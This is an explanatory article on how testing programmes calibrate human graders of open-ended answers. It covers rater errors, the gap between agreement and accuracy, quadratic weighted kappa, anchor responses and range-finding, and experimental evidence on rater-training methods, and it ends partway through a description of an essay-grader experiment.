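# Training, anchor responses and calibration for expert graders

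## What problem does grader calibration solve?

Grader calibration is the training, testing and checking that gets people who score open-ended work to apply the same standard. Tests need it when they ask for constructed responses, which are answers the test taker produces (an essay, a proof, a report) rather than selects from a list. A machine can score a multiple-choice sheet identically every time, but a person has to judge an essay, and two competent people will often give the same essay different scores.

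Graders can disagree even on very short answers. *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures* (Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea, 2011) uses the answers of 31 students in a data structures course at the University of North Texas to 80 brief questions. Two computer science graduate students, one of them the course's teaching assistant, independently graded each answer on a whole-number scale from 0 (completely incorrect) to 5 (perfect). One question asked for the main advantages of object-oriented programming, and the model answer was "Abstraction and reusability." A student wrote that objects make existing code easier to reuse and adapt, and that they split complex programs into smaller classes that are easier to understand. One grader gave this answer a 5 and the other gave it a 4.

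Both grades are defensible. The answer names reuse and describes something close to abstraction without using the word, so a grader has to decide whether the description earns full credit. The two graders' only instruction was the scale itself, which didn't settle the question. Over the whole collection, they gave the same grade 57.7% of the time and differed by one point another 22.9% of the time. On nine answers, one gave a 0 and the other a 5.

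Graders disagree less when they have a clearly worded rubric, or marking scheme, which is a set of written rules for what earns each score point (a value on the scale). *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), a post from NCIEA, an American non-profit that advises on testing, describes a rubric that originally reserved a score of 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement between graders by 30% in the best case. Calibration addresses the disagreement that remains because nobody can write a rubric that foresees every answer, and because graders must still judge whether a response satisfies even a clear rule.

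### The errors graders make

When the two graders in the programming course disagreed, the teaching assistant gave the higher grade 76.6% of the time, and the two graders' averages were 4.43 and 3.94. This is a difference in severity, a grader's steady tendency to score lower than others (a "hawk") or higher (a "dove"). Jin and Eckes (2022) call severity and its opposite, leniency, arguably the most pervasive and harmful effect that graders have on scores. Differences in severity make a student's grade depend partly on who grades the paper.

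The averages do not show which of the two was out of line. The teaching assistant may have been too lenient, the other grader may have been too severe, or both may have been too lenient, one more than the other. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating quality and found that researchers did not agree on what severity meant. Some measured it from the score that the performance deserved. Others measured it from the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average performance sits there. By the midpoint test, both graders in the programming course were far too generous, but the students may have known the material.

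Drift is a change over time in how a grader applies the rubric. An essay that would have earned a 3 on Monday earns a 4 on Friday, perhaps because the grader has read two hundred weak essays in between. A whole pool of graders can drift together and still agree with each other.

A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression influences every score. If a grader scores an essay separately for argument, organisation and grammar, but fluent prose raises the argument score, the three scores carry less information than they appear to. Saal and colleagues trace research on the effect to Edward Thorndike's work of 1920 and report a distinction between two versions of it. In the weak version, the general impression affects scores only where the evidence is ambiguous, while in the strong version it changes scores even where the grader had all the evidence needed to judge independently. Halo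 is hard to detect from scores alone, because a test taker who really is equally good at everything also gets similar scores on every criterion.

Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, as when a cautious grader gives 2s and 3s on a scale from 0 to 5. This makes strong and weak work hard to tell apart. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from range restriction, which is bunching at any point of the scale. A grader who gives nearly everybody a 5 restricts the range but shows no central tendency.

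*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), an introduction to one family of statistical models for grading data, adds to these errors randomness and differential severity, which is harshness towards some test takers or tasks but not others. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) mentions fatigue, misunderstood guidelines and bad handwriting as possible causes.

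### Agreement is not accuracy

To call a score too high, we need something to compare it with. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* just assumes that a true rating exists. Testing organisations usually rely on a consensus score, which a panel of experienced graders agrees on, though it is disputed whether that consensus should count as the truth. Agreement, which is how often graders match each other, is separate from accuracy, which is how often they match the reference score.

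The two can come apart completely. Here are invented scores for five essays on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Essay | Consensus score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Graders A and B give the same wrong score on each of the five essays. This could happen if the same person had trained both of them and taught them to reward length. If Grader C gives the consensus score each time, C will disagree with A and B on all five essays, and a supervisor who looked only at agreement would send the one accurate grader for retraining.

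*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, notes in a footnote that an error all graders make produces no difference between their scores. According to the manual, good agreement therefore cannot confirm that graders are using the rubric as intended, although poor agreement does suggest that something is wrong with the rubric or the training.

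According to Saal and colleagues, people mostly use ratings when nothing more objective is available. That leaves no outside measure to check the ratings against, so agreement between independent graders has to stand in for accuracy. Saal and colleagues also cite evidence that agreement is a poor substitute. In one 1975 study, training that reduced halo lowered agreement between graders and seemed to make their ratings more accurate. That makes sense if part of the earlier agreement came from a shared general impression.

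### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the percentage of responses to which two graders give the same score. Adjacent agreement counts scores that differ slightly, normally by one point. Some reports also include exact matches in the adjacent figure, so it is worth checking which definition is used. For the programming course, exact agreement was 57.7%, and exact and adjacent agreement together came to 80.6%.

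Both figures are easy to understand but hard to compare across tests, because chance agreement varies. Two graders who picked every score with equal probability would agree half the time on a pass/fail scale but only one time in six on a six-point scale. Bunched scores also inflate the figures. If two graders each give a 3 to nine essays in ten, they can be expected to agree on at least 81% of all the essays even if they assign those scores at random.

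Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard statistic in essay scoring, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce if each kept their own mix of high and low scores but assigned them at random. It also punishes big misses much more than small ones. The formula is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

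where N is the number of score points, O counts the responses that received score i from one grader and j from the other, E is the count that chance would give, and w is the penalty. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Values below 0 are possible, and mean worse than chance.

In this example, two graders scored the same 20 essays on a scale from 1 to 3. Each cell shows how many essays received that pair of scores.

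| | Second grader: 1 | Second grader: 2 | Second grader: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| First grader: 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| First grader: 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

With three score points, the penalty is 0 for a match, 1/4 for a one-point miss and 1 for a two-point miss. The graders missed by one point on four essays and never by two, so the observed penalty is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

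The chance penalty is calculated from the expected count in each cell, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 20. The four one-point cells each get 5 × 10 / 20 = 2.5 essays, which makes 10 essays at 1/4 each, for a penalty of 2.5. The two far-corner cells each get 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 essays, which makes 2.5 essays at 1 each, for another 2.5. The total chance penalty is 5, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

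The graders in this table agree exactly on 16 of 20 essays, or 80%. If the four mismatched essays had all been two-point misses, with each grader still giving five 1s, ten 2s and five 3s, exact agreement would still be 80%, but the observed penalty would be 4 and kappa would fall to 0.20. The lower kappa is reasonable because confusing the worst essays with the best is a more serious problem than disagreeing by one point.

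Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose two graders each give a 2 to eighteen essays and a 3 to the other two, but they pick different essays for the 3s. They match on 16 out of 20 and never differ by more than a point. But with scores this uniform, chance alone would produce only 3.6 mismatches, fewer than the 4 they had, so kappa is −0.11. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of summary form, even though exact agreement was 78.6% and every pair of ratings was within one point. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports adjacent agreement alongside QWK for this reason, because scores from both people and language models clustered near their averages.

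The choice of penalty also affects kappa. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) describes two other versions, a linear one whose penalty grows in proportion to the gap and an unweighted one that penalizes every disagreement equally. For the table above, they give 0.73 and 0.68. A reported "kappa" is hard to interpret if the version isn't named.

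A respectable kappa also doesn't mean that the scores are right, even when the comparison is with the consensus. In the earlier example, Grader A scored all five essays one point too high. The squared gaps between A's scores and the consensus add up to 5, where chance would give 15.4, so QWK is about 0.68. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts the conventional bands, under which anything from 0.60 up to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Grader A falls in that band despite getting every score wrong, because a squared penalty is small for a steady one-point error. The error is obvious from A's exact agreement with the consensus, which is 0%.

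ETS therefore doesn't set one acceptable threshold for all tests. Short scales tend to produce higher exact agreement and lower QWK, so a QWK that would be worrying on a six-point essay scale might be ordinary on a scale from 0 to 2. The ETS manual suggests looking at the full cross-tabulation of scores, like the one above, which shows where the graders disagree.

### The usual programme

Large testing programmes address these errors in a fairly standard order. They begin with range-finding, a meeting at which experts score a sample of real responses and choose the anchor responses, each with an agreed score and a written explanation. Graders then train on the rubric and the anchors. Before grading live work, they must score a qualifying set of pre-scored responses accurately enough. Those who fail are commonly given a second attempt, and face retraining or dismissal from the session if they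 fail again. Once live grading starts, senior graders monitor accuracy by adding validity responses, which are pre-scored but not labelled as such, to each grader's queue. They also backrate, or re-score, a sample of each grader's work, although this compares the grader with one senior colleague and not with a consensus. Graders recalibrate at intervals, for instance before each session or after a long break, so that drift does not build up.

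People who evaluate AI systems have also become interested in grader calibration. They ask human graders to score open-ended work and often use those scores to check automated graders, so an error the human graders share can end up in both. *EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of AI-generated explanations of school science and maths problems, had 20 graders attend a calibration session and score a five-item pilot before the real work. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had three graders score a shared set of five conversations and meet to discuss their disagreements. After its pilot, *EduIllustrate* checked only how well the graders agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Alpha was above 0.60, but this check would not have caught a misreading shared by all 20 graders.

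## How are anchor responses chosen and scored?

A panel chooses the anchors at a range-finding meeting, where it looks for real responses across the full range of scores. These responses show graders what the rubric means in practice.

*Math Released Item 2021 Grade 6 Expanded Form* (2022), scoring materials from the Council of Chief State School Officers (CCSSO), a body of US state education heads, contains an example of anchor responses clarifying a rubric. Students had to write 604.29 in expanded form. The rubric lists (6 × 100) + (4 × 1) + (2 × 1/10) + (9 × 1/100) as a correct answer, along with a decimal version, and allows any "other valid response." One student wrote 600 + 4 + 0.2 + 0.09, and another wrote 600 + 4 + .29. A grader with only the rubric could reasonably accept both or reject both. In the anchor set, the first response earns the credit and the second doesn't.

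### Range-finding step by step

The panel starts with a sample of responses. Poor's patent on range-finding software, *Methods for range finding of open-ended assessments*, describes drawing the sample either from the live test or from a smaller field test held beforehand. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American students, pilots its questions first. According to NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs NAEP, about 500 students answer each pilot question. NCES provides 200 sample responses per question for choosing the training material. ETS recommends giving the panel as many responses as possible.

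Panel members then have to learn the question and the rubric. OSPI's *WCAS Field Test Rangefinding Work Group* describes how Washington State's education office does this for the short answers on its science test. Staff read the question aloud to a group of educators, who each write an answer before the group reads the rubric. The educators score a response with the rubric, discuss the rubric and note any revisions. They go through the proposed anchors one at a time, then each scores all the practice papers alone, using the revised rubric and the anchors. The group discusses these papers one by one and finishes by approving the rubric and the annotations. The group gets through three or four sets of responses a day.

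When panel members score responses alone before discussing them, their scores show how much they disagree. Once a senior member has announced a 3, the others may look for reasons to give a 3. In the traditional routine that Poor describes, one member picked a likely example of a score and at least one colleague confirmed it. This is faster, but a weaker check if the colleague already knows the proposed score.

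The discussion should end in a consensus score. ETS asks for a "true consensus" of content experts, not just a majority vote. Suppose five panellists give an essay 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. A vote would make it a 3, but two experts would still think it deserved a 2, and a trainee who gave it a 2 would have a fair complaint. If the two overlooked something in the essay, they can change their minds once a colleague points it out. If all five read the essay correctly and still disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, and the panel has to revise it or drop the essay. ETS warns that a sample response without a clear and definitive consensus score may cause errors in live grading.

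A revision can be very small. ETS gives an example of a social studies rubric that awards 2 points for accurately presenting two pieces of evidence and 1 point for one piece. If a student states a fact and then repeats it with a date added, some panellists might count two pieces of evidence and others one. The panel could add a written rule that a repeated fact counts once, then recheck the responses it has already scored, because the rule may change some of the scores. In Washington, OSPI has the group confirm after each round of changes that the written materials capture every scoring decision. NAEP's standing committee of educators, subject experts and curriculum specialists also uses the training samples to refine the scoring guides before grading begins. Refinements can continue during grader training, and NCES has trainers and supervisors keep notes on any they make to the guides, anchors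 or practice papers.

The annotation explains the consensus score to people who didn't help set it. In CCSSO's format, an annotation goes through the rubric one element at a time, quotes the part of the response that earns or fails to earn each element, and keeps the student's spelling. It may also record a scoring decision. For example, one student rounded 604.29 correctly but gave no valid reason why a subtraction was right, so the annotation credits the rounding and identifies the missing reasoning.

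Some annotations are less helpful. For the answer 600 + 4 + .29, CCSSO quotes the answer and says it isn't correct expanded form, but doesn't explain why. Presumably the problem is that .29 combines the tenths and hundredths. Including that reason would also help graders score similar answers that the panel never saw.

### Four sets from one pool

Testing programmes divide the scored responses into sets that graders meet at different times.

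| Set | When graders meet it | When they learn the score | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | At the start of training, and afterwards for reference | Immediately, with an annotation | To show what each score looks like |
| Practice | After the anchors | After scoring it themselves | To try out the scale and discuss mistakes |
| Qualifying | At the end of training | Only after the test, if at all | To decide who may grade |
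| Validity | During live grading, unmarked | Only afterwards, if at all | To measure accuracy on the job |

According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), each NAEP grader receives a packet containing the question, any reading passage or other accompanying material, the scoring guide, the anchors, one or more practice sets, and the qualifying sets. The trainer reads the question and the description of each score level aloud. The group then works through the anchors and moves on to the practice sets.

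According to NCES's *Practice Sets* (2008), graders usually practice on one or two sets of 10 to 12 papers, each set in random order. The papers cover every score and different levels within a score, such as a high 2 and a low 2, and include both clear examples and papers on the border between two scores. Graders score a set on their own, and the trainer counts how many gave each paper each score. The trainer may ask someone to defend a score before revealing the correct one. The easier papers usually come in the first set and the harder ones in the second, which is a sensible way to teach, though NCES offers no experimental evidence for the order.

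To score longer questions and some complicated short ones, graders must also pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers, with pass marks from 70% to 90% exact agreement depending on the length of the scale. These sets also cover the range of scores and common types of answer, but NCES mentions borderline papers only for the practice sets. NCES's *Archiving Scoring Materials* (2008) explains that when scoring ends, staff archive the revised sets and separate calibration sets for the next assessment.

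The state mathematics item from CCSSO has 15 anchors and 10 practice papers. The question has two parts, each worth 0 to 2 points, and the anchors include all nine possible pairs of scores. They run from best to worst, with three anchors at each total from 4 to 0. The practice papers are not sorted by score, so a grader can't guess a score from a paper's position. They have no annotations, and the answer key comes at the end.

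When the sets come from one pool, a scoring mistake can end up in all of them. ETS, for example, uses its scored samples for training, qualifying tests and monitoring. If the panel misjudges a certain type of response, trainers may teach the wrong score, the qualifying test may reward graders who learned it, and the validity responses may make those graders look accurate.

### What the anchors should cover

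ETS asks for anchors at every score point, with different approaches and styles within each. Written anchors should vary in vocabulary, grammar and length, and spoken anchors in accent, tone and speed. Where possible, the anchors should also reflect the backgrounds of the people taking the test. If every top-scoring anchor is long and formal, graders may conclude that length and formality earn the top score.

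Students could earn the same score on the grade 6 item in different ways. They had to identify the mistakes in an expression that put three of the digits one place too high. One student listed the three wrong terms and explained that you can't do them. Another explained that the 4, the 2 and the 9 had all moved over by one place value. Both earned the point, so graders can see that a student doesn't have to explain the underlying pattern.

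The Texas Education Agency's *Grade 5 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2025) has a similar example in writing. Students write an essay on how technology has affected animation, and a grader awards up to 3 points for organisation and ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. Two of the sample essays received a total of 2. One is short and thinly developed but readable, and earned a point on each scale. The other says more about the subject and earned both of its points for organisation and ideas, despite run-on sentences and many spelling mistakes. Graders who saw only one of these essays might form too narrow an idea of what a 2 looks like.

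ETS also wants anchors for atypical responses, such as answers that are off topic or impossible to score. Graders need to know how to score these, or when to pass them to someone more experienced. One essay that Texas scored 0 consists almost entirely of sentences copied from the article students had to read. The copied sentences are fluent, so a hurried grader might reward them. According to the annotation, the response has no central idea and never addresses the prompt.

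ETS asks testing programmes to document how they chose the anchors and reached the consensus scores, and to record the names and qualifications of the panel. The members should be test developers or senior graders who have consistently met performance standards. Recording the panellists' individual first scores would also be useful, because the consensus score alone doesn't show whether they agreed at once or only after long discussion.

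### Finding the rare scores

A random sample of responses often has many middling ones and very few at the ends of the scale. Poor notes that some tests set such a high standard that the sample may contain no top-scoring responses. Panels working on paper spent most of their time reading responses at the same one or two score points, and resorted to skimming the pile for ones that looked good.

Poor's solution is to use other information about the students to decide which responses the panel should read next. A scanner captures the written answers as images and links them to each student's multiple-choice results. The panel begins with a random or arbitrary batch and finds examples of the common scores. If it still needs examples of a 5 or a 6 on a six-point scale, it can ask for essays by students who got 90 to 100 of the multiple-choice questions right. The software can also sort students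 by earlier test scores, course grades, teachers' ratings or the students' ratings of their own performance. The experts still read and score each essay themselves.

This saves time but could distort the anchors. A student who does badly on multiple-choice questions may still write an excellent essay, and the search will tend to miss it. If excellent essays by weak test takers differ in style from those by strong ones, the top anchors will represent only one of the styles that ETS wants panels to include. A panel could reduce the problem by also reading some essays from low-scoring students, but it would have to read more essays for each anchor it found.

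### Why anchors are cleaner than live work

The simplest way to get trustworthy consensus scores is to keep only the responses that every panellist independently scored the same. This also removes most of the difficult responses.

Suppose five panellists independently score 40 responses. On 24 of them the right score is clear, and each panellist gives it 95% of the time. The other 16 lie on the border between two scores, and each panellist has a 60% chance of giving one score and a 40% chance of giving the other. The chance that all five agree is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for a clear response and 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 0.09, for a border response.

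| | Clear responses | Border responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Expected to be unanimous | 18.6 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Share of the sample | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of the unanimous set | 93% | 7% | 100% |

Border responses make up 40% of the sample but only 7% of what the panel keeps. A new grader who is exactly as good as the panellists would match the consensus score about 92% of the time on the unanimous set. On all 40 responses, counting the more popular score as correct for the border ones, the same grader would match 81% of the time. The rate is lower because the full sample, like live work, contains a larger share of responses on which experts disagree.

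Keeping responses on which at least four of the five panelists agree would make the set more like live work. About 30 responses would remain, and 22% of them would be border cases. But for roughly one in five of those border cases, the panel would have settled on the less popular of the two scores, and graders would learn that score as correct. A stricter rule gives better scores but leaves an easier set of responses.

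One solution is to use different responses for different purposes. Clear responses make good anchors because a new grader needs to know what an ordinary 3 looks like. Responses on the border between two scores are more useful in practice sets, where NCES puts them, because a trainer can explain why a paper gets one score rather than the other. They would also make a qualifying test more like the real job, but only if the panel had discussed each one and could defend its score.

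### Experiments on the choice of anchors

*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) tested whether the choice of anchors matters when the rubric stays the same. Two groups of graders scored the same writing samples, one using anchors from a single grade level and the other using anchors from three. The groups gave different scores and also ranked the samples differently. If the wider set of anchors had only made graders harsher, the ranking would have stayed about the same. The researchers presumed that the anchors caused the difference, rather than one group being more severe than the other. That is plausible, but it remains an assumption because different people scored under each condition.

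British experiments on exemplar scripts (marked sample papers) had a less encouraging result. In one study in *What makes marking reliable* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2010), all the examiners received a mark scheme, and some also received exemplar scripts and feedback on how they had marked them. The exemplars brought no demonstrable improvement in marking reliability. *Tools for the trade*, by Greatorex, describes work with examiners for the GCSE, the exam English pupils take at about 16. English examiners in that work received scripts from the centre of a range of marks.

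Anchors did better in a Dutch experiment whose graders had much less guidance. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds*, had 36 undergraduates score persuasive letters by primary school pupils without training. Eleven gave each letter an overall mark from 1 to 10 with a short list of criteria in mind. Thirteen filled in a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items. The other twelve compared each letter with five annotated sample texts, placed at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 on an open-ended scale. The researchers had picked these five partly because a jury of three closely agreed on them, which makes them similar to the unanimous set above.

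Differences between graders accounted for 35% of the variation in the overall marks, but only 8% when graders used the sample texts or, without any sample texts, the checklist. Consistency between graders, however, didn't improve significantly. For letters about a chocolate bar promotion, the estimated reliability of a single grader was 0.64 with the sample texts and 0.48 with overall marks. For letters about collecting Smurfs, it was 0.48 with the sample texts and 0.60 without them. The reliability statistic ignores severity, so a harsh grader and a lenient one who put the letters in the same order count as perfectly consistent. The sample texts seem to have made graders more similar in severity without making them agree more about which letters were better.

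This may also help explain the British result. A detailed mark scheme already gives examiners much of what the Dutch students got from the sample texts, so exemplars would add less. The explanation is tentative because the two studies measured different things in different ways.

Bouwer and colleagues tested whether anchors still work on writing that doesn't resemble them. Ten students scored 120 texts each, five using the chocolate anchors and five using the Smurf ones. When the texts were persuasive letters on a different topic, consistency among the five graders barely changed, going from 0.92 to 0.90 in one group and from 0.91 to 0.92 in the other. It fell to 0.87 and 0.84 when the texts were letters of advice to another pupil, though only the fall to 0.84 was statistically significant. The students found the advice letters much harder to score, but they always scored them last, so fatigue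 could explain some of the decline.

The researchers suggest that teachers who can't build a full scale might begin with one sample text of average quality and gradually add more, but they didn't test this. Everyone who used sample texts in these experiments had five, so the results don't show whether one or two would have worked as well.

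## Which kinds of training make graders more accurate?

The Dutch students who scored letters against sample texts had no training, but testing programmes normally train their graders and pay them for the hours, so it matters which kind of training works. Most of the evidence comes from personnel psychology, where researchers train people, often undergraduates, to rate how well employees do their jobs. Essay graders get similar training, but far fewer experiments have tested it on them.

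### Four kinds of training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted training programmes into four types, and researchers still use their labels.

Rater-error training teaches graders to recognise and avoid suspicious scoring patterns such as leniency, halo and central tendency. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014), a University of Georgia thesis, describes a 1978 experiment by Bernardin in which 80 college students rated their instructors. Some students had an hour of training and others had five minutes. The training defined each error, showed graphs of how it looks in a set of scores, and had students practise judging such patterns, but it did not cover what good teaching looks like.

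Performance-dimension training explains the criteria, which personnel psychologists call dimensions. Graders study what each criterion means before they score anything. They also help to design or review the rating scale, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). *Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessment in the health professions, lists typical activities, such as comparing effective with ineffective performances and contrasting neighbouring levels of quality. Essay graders might use a session to decide whether a missing conclusion counts against organisation or against ideas.

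Frame-of-reference training adds practice at scoring. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981. In their version, trainees rate a fictitious employee, justify their ratings, and then discuss how those ratings differ from the correct ones. The anchors and practice sets that NAEP graders work through serve much the same purpose. McClellan's *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010) describes a similar routine at ETS that may take many days. When the training is online, written commentaries replace the group discussion.

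Behavioural-observation training teaches graders to notice and remember behaviour. Trainees may learn to take notes or keep a diary of what an employee does, and to separate what they saw from what they inferred. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested this skill by showing people an 18-minute film and giving them a list of 155 events, 40 of which were not in the film. The skill probably matters less for essays, because graders can reread them.

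Programmes often combine these methods. *Enhancing Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety Performance*, a study of teamwork among hospital staff, gave its 12 graders 10 minutes on common errors, 40 minutes on the criteria, and a 60-minute frame-of-reference discussion of their results.

Researchers also classify the same training differently. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested what she called accuracy training, which Raczynski classifies as frame-of-reference training and Rosales Sánchez and colleagues classify as performance-dimension training. How a review classifies an experiment affects the averages it reports for each type of training.

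### What the meta-analyses found

Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis pooled 29 studies, most of them about ratings of job performance, and examined four outcomes: halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated it for frame-of-reference training in *Rater training revisited* (2012), using more than four times as many studies.

Researchers usually report results like these as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report the following figures from the two reviews. The last column shows what each figure means in practice if accuracy follows a bell curve.

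| Training | Outcome | Review | *d* | Untrained graders whom the average trained grader beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference | Rating accuracy | 1994 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Frame-of-reference | Rating accuracy | 2012 | 0.50 | 69% |
| Behavioural-observation | Rating accuracy | 1994 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Behavioural-observation | Observational accuracy | 1994 | 0.49 | 69% |

The 2012 figure for frame-of-reference training is safer to rely on because it is based on many more studies, and it is still a respectable gain. Behavioural-observation training has had little study, so its 0.77 needs more caution than the table suggests. Performance-dimension training has been studied even less, and Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found no study of its effect on accuracy when used alone. *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes*, a thesis on when this training works,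 did find more accurate ratings in its trained groups, but less accurate ratings among people who had to multitask.

Training that helps on average may not help in every setting. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomised 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing. The training had no significant effect.

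The size of the gain also depends on what "accuracy" means. Suppose a grader scores *n* essays on *m* criteria, and write *t* for the expert score and *r* for the grader's. Raczynski compares two measures:

$$\text{leniency index} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(t_{ij}-r_{ij}), \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lvert t_{ij}-r_{ij}\rvert$$

In his example, a grader scores four essays on four criteria, and every score is one point too high on two of the essays and one point too low on the other two. The leniency index is 0, which looks perfect, although all 16 scores are wrong. The distance is 1, which correctly reflects the one-point errors.

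Other researchers correlate a grader's scores with the experts' scores, using a measure the psychologist Walter Borman developed. It has the opposite weakness, because it would give a perfect result to Grader A from the first section, whose scores were all one point too high. Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training produced some of its largest gains on Borman's measure and on accuracy about what the person being rated actually did. So training may help graders tell strong work from weak more than it helps them give the exact score, which testing programmes need if they set a pass mark for exact agreement.

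### Why fewer "errors" can mean worse scores

Rater-error training assumes that certain patterns in scores are mistakes. Often they are, but sometimes the scores are correct. Suppose a grader scores three essays from 1 to 5 for argument, organisation and grammar, before and after a session on avoiding halo and leniency.

| Essay | Consensus scores | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
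| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

The grader gets seven of the nine scores right before training and only four right afterward. Before training, the grader gives each essay the same score on all three criteria, which looks like halo, and the scores average 3.7 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, which looks like leniency. After training, the scores vary within every essay and average 3.3, so both apparent errors have shrunk. But the essays were in fact fairly even across the criteria, and two of them were good, so the grader has learned to spread the scores out without learning anything about the essays.

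In a 1980 experiment that Raczynski reviews, Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training, and had them rate two instructors on 13 dimensions. The students with error training showed less leniency and less halo, but they were significantly less accurate than both other groups. Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy against scores from an independent group of raters. They don't describe those raters' qualifications, so the raters may not have been experts.

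Later experiments found that error training did less damage but did not improve accuracy. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) found that training reduced halo and left accuracy unchanged. One weakness, as Raczynski points out, is that the experts used a different rating scale from the 123 people they were compared with. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both, or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training improved accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but did not reduce leniency or improve accuracy. People who received both kinds were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone, perhaps because they were still trying to avoid certain patterns while applying the standard.

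*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of error and measures of accuracy. The amount of halo or leniency a grader shows is therefore almost no help in predicting their accuracy.

This evidence counts against teaching people to avoid patterns, but it is less relevant to showing them cases where a pattern would be wrong. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues included some error training in a programme that combined all four types, and it did best. Their first study put 85 psychology students into five groups, which received dimension training with frame-of-reference training, observation training, error training, all four types, or no training. A second study used 42 employees. People trained in errors knew more about bias than those without such training, but people given all four types came closest to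 the expert judges when rating an employee's main tasks.

That conflicts with Pulakos's finding that adding error training does harm. The combined programme covered everything in the others, so its members presumably had more instruction overall, and the design can't separate the effect of combining types of training from the effect of more instruction. The groups were also small, with 15 to 19 students each, and students signed up for sessions by when they were free.

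### Practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, examples, practice, feedback and discussion. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tried to separate them. They argued that earlier experiments had used weak control groups, which made it easy for training to look effective, and designed a more demanding control group. Repeated practice at rating still improved accuracy.

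Written descriptions alone may not be enough, even for specialists. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* reports a study in which search-dog handlers received a list of benchmarks for judging a dog's search. The list was not enough for at least some handlers, and the researchers suggest that discussing and seeing examples of each level might help.

Feedback can come after each practice response or at the end of a set. In the classroom training that McClellan describes, everyone scores the whole set before the trainer explains the answers, so a grader who has misread a rule may apply it wrongly ten times before finding out. *Systems and Methods for Computer-Based Training of Crowd-Sourced Raters* (Attali, 2020), an ETS patent, describes a program in which each trainee works alone with the task, the rubric and a series of training responses. The program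 gives feedback almost immediately after the trainee enters each score, and it also scores the trainee's rating. It then selects qualified graders by comparing their performance in training with a statistical model.

Attali's program accepts trainees regardless of experience. This makes sense if graders mostly need to learn one rubric, but much less sense if judging the work takes knowledge that a few practice sessions can't supply. The program is described in a patent, which doesn't have to show that an invention beats the alternatives, so it remains open whether immediate feedback produces better graders than feedback after each set.

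### Experiments with essay graders

Raczynski ran an experiment during actual grader preparation for a Georgia writing test, in which grade 10 students argued for or against online high school courses. He randomly assigned 66 graders, all of whom had worked on at least one earlier scoring project, to group training or self-paced training, and 62 finished. On the previous project, both halves had matched expert scores 64.7% of the time.

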